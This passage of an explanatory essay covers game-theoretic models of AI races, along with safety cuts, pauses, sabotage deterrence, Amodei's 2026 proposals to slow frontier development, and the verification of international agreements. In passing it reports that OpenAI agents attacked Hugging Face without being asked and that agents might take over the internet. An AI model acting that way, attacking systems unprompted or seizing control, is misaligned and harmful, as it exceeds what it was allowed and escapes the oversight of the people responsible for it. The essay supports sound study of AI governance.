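Hostility (h) also reflects the prize for coming first, because it measures how much more a developer values its own success than a rival's. A developer would put h near 1 if it believed the winner would gain a decisive strategic advantage, and lower if it expected several companies to share the market.

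Suppose that nobody knows how able any of the n developers is, including their own. If one of them lowers its safety by a small amount, x, its chance of winning rises by x/μ, and each extra win is worth safety × h. But it would have won one race in n anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which costs x/n. The gain and the cost balance when:

safety = μ / (h × n)

If the formula gives more than 1, every developer chooses full safety. With two developers, μ = 1 and h = 0.5, both choose full safety and there is no disaster. If h rises to 1, both choose a safety level of 0.5, and half of all races end in disaster.

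Suppose both developers start at full safety and one considers cutting its own to 0.9. Its chance of winning would rise from 50% to 59.5%. If h is 0.5, the expected value of the race to that developer would fall from 0.75 to 0.74, so it stays at full safety. If h is 1, the expected value would rise from 0.50 to 0.54, so it cuts. Its rival does the same, and both keep cutting until they reach 0.5. Each still has a 50% chance of winning, but the expected value of the race to each has fallen from 0.50 to 0.25.

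This happens whether or not the prize is real. Suppose a rival's success would lower each developer's payoff by 0.5, but both developers believe the loss would be 1. Their mistake turns a safe race into one with a 50% chance of disaster, which halves the race's true value to each of them from 0.75 to 0.375.

More competitors raise the chance of disaster. With five developers and h at 1, each chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest merging teams and building trust between them. They also found that information can be dangerous. The table gives the chance of disaster with two developers and μ at 1.

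| What each developer knows | h = 0.5 | h = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 0% | 50% |
| Only its own ability | 56% | 67% |
| Both developers' abilities | 42% | 67% |

A developer that knows only its own ability cuts safety most when it is weak, because it has little hope of winning otherwise. If both abilities are public, the leader's safety equals its lead in ability divided by h, up to a maximum of 1. If h is 1, a leader that is 0.6 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.6, and one that is 0.1 ahead chooses 0.1.

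### When small leads decide the race

In that model, the developer with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for luck, which seems more realistic for research. In their version, which has two competing states, the chance that a state wins is:

1 / (1 + e^(−m × lead))

"Lead" is the difference between the two scores, and m measures how decisive the race is. With a lead of 0.2, a state has a 55% chance of winning if m is 1 and an 88% chance if m is 10. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety then greatly increases the chance of winning.

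Emery-Xu and colleagues expect m to be low when researchers have to search a wide range of ideas for one that works, and high when a new technology refines an existing one. This suggests that a search for an unknown algorithm may be less dangerous than a contest to scale up a known method, because cutting corners does little to help a developer whose success depends mostly on luck.

The value of openness depends on how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small lead determines who wins. States that learn they are far apart in capability compete less, but states that learn they are close may drastically cut safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the first effect is usually stronger, so public information is safer than private information unless the race is very decisive. Someone who thinks a small lead will settle the race therefore has an additional reason to oppose openness.

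*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a related model, examines when a state uses a risky technology before learning to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the follower is not very capable, the follower waits until it has caught up with the leader. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some experimental support for the idea that followers take risks, though a simplified game is limited evidence about companies and governments.

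### How a leader can spend its lead

A developer that is ahead can slow down and use the time to test its models, study how they work and improve its security. But if it believes a decisive lead is possible, it may prefer to use that time to try to win the race outright.

Gan estimates how much the leader could lower the risk of catastrophe by using those months for safety work. In the scenario behind his catch-up formula, the leader can stop for 12 months before losing its lead. The chance of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race, but 29% if the leader pauses for 12 months and moves its research compute into safety. These figures aren't forecasts, since their main inputs, like the 12 months, come from the AI Futures Project's scenario. Gan also assumes that the danger ends when the first country finishes, for example because it can then defend everyone against the other's AI. If the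 follower's AI stays dangerous, the pause lowers the risk only from 99% to 94%.

A badly timed slowdown can increase the danger. Gan tested a rule that slows the leader whenever its monthly risk gets too high. The total risk rose from 80% to 97%, because the rule delayed the leader mostly near the end, when the follower could build AI as capable as the leader's.

Slowing down may shrink the United States' lead less than it seems, because Chinese developers learn so much from American ones. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't learn so much from American developers. If American companies held each model back for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have to wait about six months longer to learn from it, so the gap might hardly change. ChinaTalk concludes that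 the United States could regulate its own companies without an agreement with China. But delaying releases doesn't slow research inside the companies, so it would do little about the risk from models they use internally.

### Policies for keeping a lead

Governments and companies that expect a lead to be decisive will try to protect it. Gan compares restrictions on the follower's hardware with better protection of the leader's algorithms. The last column applies if the leader pauses for as long as it can without losing its lead.

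| Change | Time to catch a halted leader | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 29% |
| Follower's research capacity grows half as fast | 13.3 months | 24% |
| Follower's own research is 25% slower | 13.5 months | 24% |
| Diffusion is half as fast | 14.9 months | 18% |

The best argument for secrecy is that halving diffusion gives the leader almost three more months, the largest gain in the table. However, Gan leaves out the cost. The main objection is that secrecy can stop safety methods from spreading. If the follower's AI stays dangerous after the leader finishes, the risk is still 94% with a 12-month pause, but it falls to 47% if the follower adopts half of the leader's progress on safety. A company could publish its safety research and keep the rest secret, but some methods make a model both safer and more capable.

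Because chips are physical objects, export controls on them can still work after an idea has leaked. But an algorithm that needed much less compute would weaken these controls. Export controls can also lead the other side to believe it is in a hostile race, which makes everyone less careful in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

Limits on distillation slow followers without restricting trade in chips or the followers' own research. But ChinaTalk's estimate also includes stolen secrets, published research and efficiency methods that American companies have already tested, so a follower that lost access to the leader's models could rely more on these other sources.

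The case for racing to win is that somebody will build very powerful AI, so it should be whoever will use it most responsibly. Amodei makes a version of this argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), writing that authoritarian states must not build it first. He also argues that a leading company can start a "race to the top" on safety. When recruits tell other companies that they chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. If so, safety can also help a company compete, whereas the race models treat it only as a disadvantage.

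But Amodei concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's strategy encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as better safety. Every developer can think of itself as the responsible one, so the argument for being ahead gives none of them a reason to stop.

### Threats of sabotage

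*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues instead that if one state came close to dominating the world with AI, its rivals would sabotage the project to protect themselves. They might start with covert cyberattacks on training runs and eventually bomb data centres. If every state expects this, none has much to gain from trying to dominate. The paper calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

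Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI project is attractive as a deterrent because it doesn't require rivals to trust each other or sign anything. Large data centres are hard to hide and depend on power and cooling systems that an attacker could damage. The main objection is that a rival has to know when to act. Under nuclear deterrence, states threaten to retaliate after an attack, which is usually obvious, but sabotage has to come before the decisive lead exists. A secret algorithm might produce a sudden jump in AI capability at a data centre that looked the same as it had the week before.

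A false alarm could be as dangerous as a real breakthrough. A state that thinks a lead will be decisive might misread an ordinary training run, bomb the data centre, and start a war over an advantage that was never possible. It would have much less reason to take that risk if it expected only a modest advantage.

### Amodei's proposal to slow down

In September 2026 Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers should increase AI's capabilities more slowly. His reasons were that AI's growing role in building its successors had drastically sped up progress since the summer, and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, without anyone asking them to. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents might take over the entire internet. He thought an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the danger.

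Amodei proposed three steps, which developers and governments don't have to take strictly in order.

- Outside evaluators work inside each frontier company with access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) notes that the American government would have to exempt these talks from competition law.
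- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes four levels of ambition, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI endorsed Amodei's essay within two days. President Trump rejected a slowdown, called fear of AI a "hoax" and said that "whoever wins AI, wins". He was more open to outside checks. Amodei says the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with AI companies, called for steps similar to his embedded evaluators. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The accusation had some basis, since Amodei also supports keeping advanced chips and chipmaking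 equipment from China, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports.

The New Indian Express uses a model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute to explain why Trump's remark matters. This seems to be the model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), where the "winner's advantage" has a value from 0 to 1. The newspaper describes four cases. Two countries may both pause, both race, or both want to pause but fear that the other will cheat. In the fourth case, called "Subversion" in the model, the leader pauses and the follower races to overtake it.

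Trump's remark corresponds to a winner's advantage of 1 in the model, the value that leaves the least room for a rational agreement. According to the newspaper, Amodei's essay assumes the "Subversion" case and relies on chip controls to hold the follower back. But in the model, that case ends when the follower becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips. Sharing evidence of AI accidents with China might therefore do more to bring about an agreement than another export restriction, if China believed the evidence.

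On 30 November Amodei published more detailed proposals for American law. Under them, a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one, except for safety work, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait and delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* adds that the delay helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 internal security problems.

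In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) calls a 14-day wait per generation hopelessly inadequate. Even if AI needed six more generations to become dangerous, which he considers optimistic, the waits would total only 12 weeks. He wants developers to stop. Amodei considers a halt infeasible and undesirable, and describes the 14-day wait as a first small step.

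One reason for such small steps is that no company wants to stop alone. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), an economic model of competing companies, finds that if the risk of disaster is high relative to profits, each company would stop if and only if its rivals did. When companies can't reliably tell whether the others have stopped, each waits for the others to give up first.

### Plan A and the agreement clock

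The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026) describes how two rival countries might stop together. According to Gan's summary, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They pause in 2035, when AI has reached the level of the best human experts, and resume in 2040. Each country declares its compute, and inspectors count chips and audit data centres. Developers train models only in audited clusters and make their research transparent.

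Gan examines whether an agreement like this could last. In his scenario, both countries stop improving their AI but keep adding chips, so that compute doubles every six months and reaches 16 times its starting level after two years. He assumes diminishing returns, so this makes research only four times as fast. If the follower starts cheating at the beginning of the pause, it needs 12 months to catch a leader that stays halted. If it starts after one year, it needs 8.6 months, and after two years, 5.7 months. The longer the pause lasts, the less time the leader has to discover the cheating and respond, even though the capability gap hasn't changed.

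Suppose inspections would uncover a secret project at an average rate of m times a month, and the other country has w months to respond. The chance of catching the cheat in time is 1 − e^(−m × w). Gan gives cooperation a value of 2.5 to each country, successful cheating 3.2 and an open race 1.0. A country caught in time ends up in the open race, so cheating doesn't pay if:

m × w ≥ ln((3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)) ≈ 0.383

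This requires only a 32% chance of catching the cheat. But monitoring that makes m discoveries a month reduces each country's payoff by 27 × m, and neither will accept a reduction larger than the 1.5 it gains by cooperating instead of racing. The highest monitoring rate they will accept is therefore 1.5 / 27, or about 0.056 discoveries a month. At that rate, each country needs at least 6.9 months to respond, and the time available falls below this after 18.9 months. The table shows how other assumptions change the limit for a planned 36-month pause.

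| Case | Response time needed | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|---|
| Main example | 6.9 months | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 5.4 months | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.4 months | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.8 months | never |
| Follower has as much compute as the leader | 6.9 months | never |

Matching safety research helps by making cooperation safer and therefore more valuable. By 31.8 months, the follower would need longer to catch up than the 4.2 months left in the pause, so the leader would restart on schedule before losing its lead. Gan's calculation no longer applies at that point, so the 31.8-month figure doesn't mark when cooperation breaks down.

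Gan chose the values of cooperation, cheating and racing himself and says no evidence guides some of them. He also assumes that the follower always takes 12 months to respond if the leader cheats. If that time shrinks as compute grows, the main limit may fall from 18.9 months to 12.4. With the much higher risks in the AI Futures Project's scenario, a race at the start would be so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to cheating. Its threat to restart would then not deter cheating, and cooperation could hold only between about months 6 and 10. Even where cooperation is possible, both countries might still race.

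The results also depend on a belief in decisive leads, because Gan assumes that a country loses its strategic position as soon as its rival overtakes it, even temporarily. In his scenario, a follower that cheated from the start of the 36-month pause would overtake the leader, but the leader would restart and still finish first, in month 39.6. If only finishing first mattered, cheating would gain the follower much less. Governments that fear every temporary lead will therefore find an agreement harder to keep.

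Plan A's pause lasts 60 months, much longer than any limit in the table. A pause that long would work in Gan's model only with cheaper monitoring, a faster response or slower growth in compute. If compute doubles every three months instead of six, the main limit falls to 10.9 months, so an agreement to build fewer chips should raise it.

### Counting chips and inspecting ideas

Gan's clock depends on chips, which inspectors can count. A better algorithm needs no new hardware, so inspectors could easily miss it. Suppose a treaty limits each training run to 10²⁵ operations. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the same limit would allow the equivalent of 9 × 10²⁵ operations after two years and more than 2 × 10²⁷ after five. Inspectors counting chips would see no change even after a secret tenfold breakthrough, just as they would have seen nothing unusual while Claude worked out Anthropic's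 new attack on encryption.

Earlier arms treaties mostly avoided the problem of verification by limiting activities that other countries could detect. The New Indian Express points out that the 1963 test-ban treaty covered nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground, where other countries couldn't reliably detect them. Amodei compares his speed limit on AI self-improvement to the SALT treaties, but those capped missiles, which countries could count by satellite. A data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions.

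Amodei's November essay offers a partial solution. He would rather limit what a model can do than limit compute, so a developer couldn't get around the rules with a more efficient algorithm. But someone would have to measure a model's abilities reliably, and Nathan Lambert argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier. A country could also keep its best model away from the inspectors.

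Inspectors working inside the laboratories could look at the research itself, but they would learn the algorithms they were checking. A country might refuse to let a rival's inspectors see its best methods, and it would refuse more firmly the more decisive it thought those methods were. Gan cites Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's argument that arms control is rare because the openness needed to check it can threaten a country's security. His own calculation leaves out this risk. Neutral inspectors might reduce it, but both governments would have to trust them with their secrets.

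The United States and China have not come close to inspections of this kind. During a Chinese state visit in September 2026, the White House announced steps towards further cooperation and a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed these steps. A hotline could stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it wouldn't limit what either side can build. By early December, neither government appeared to have accepted any limit on frontier AI.
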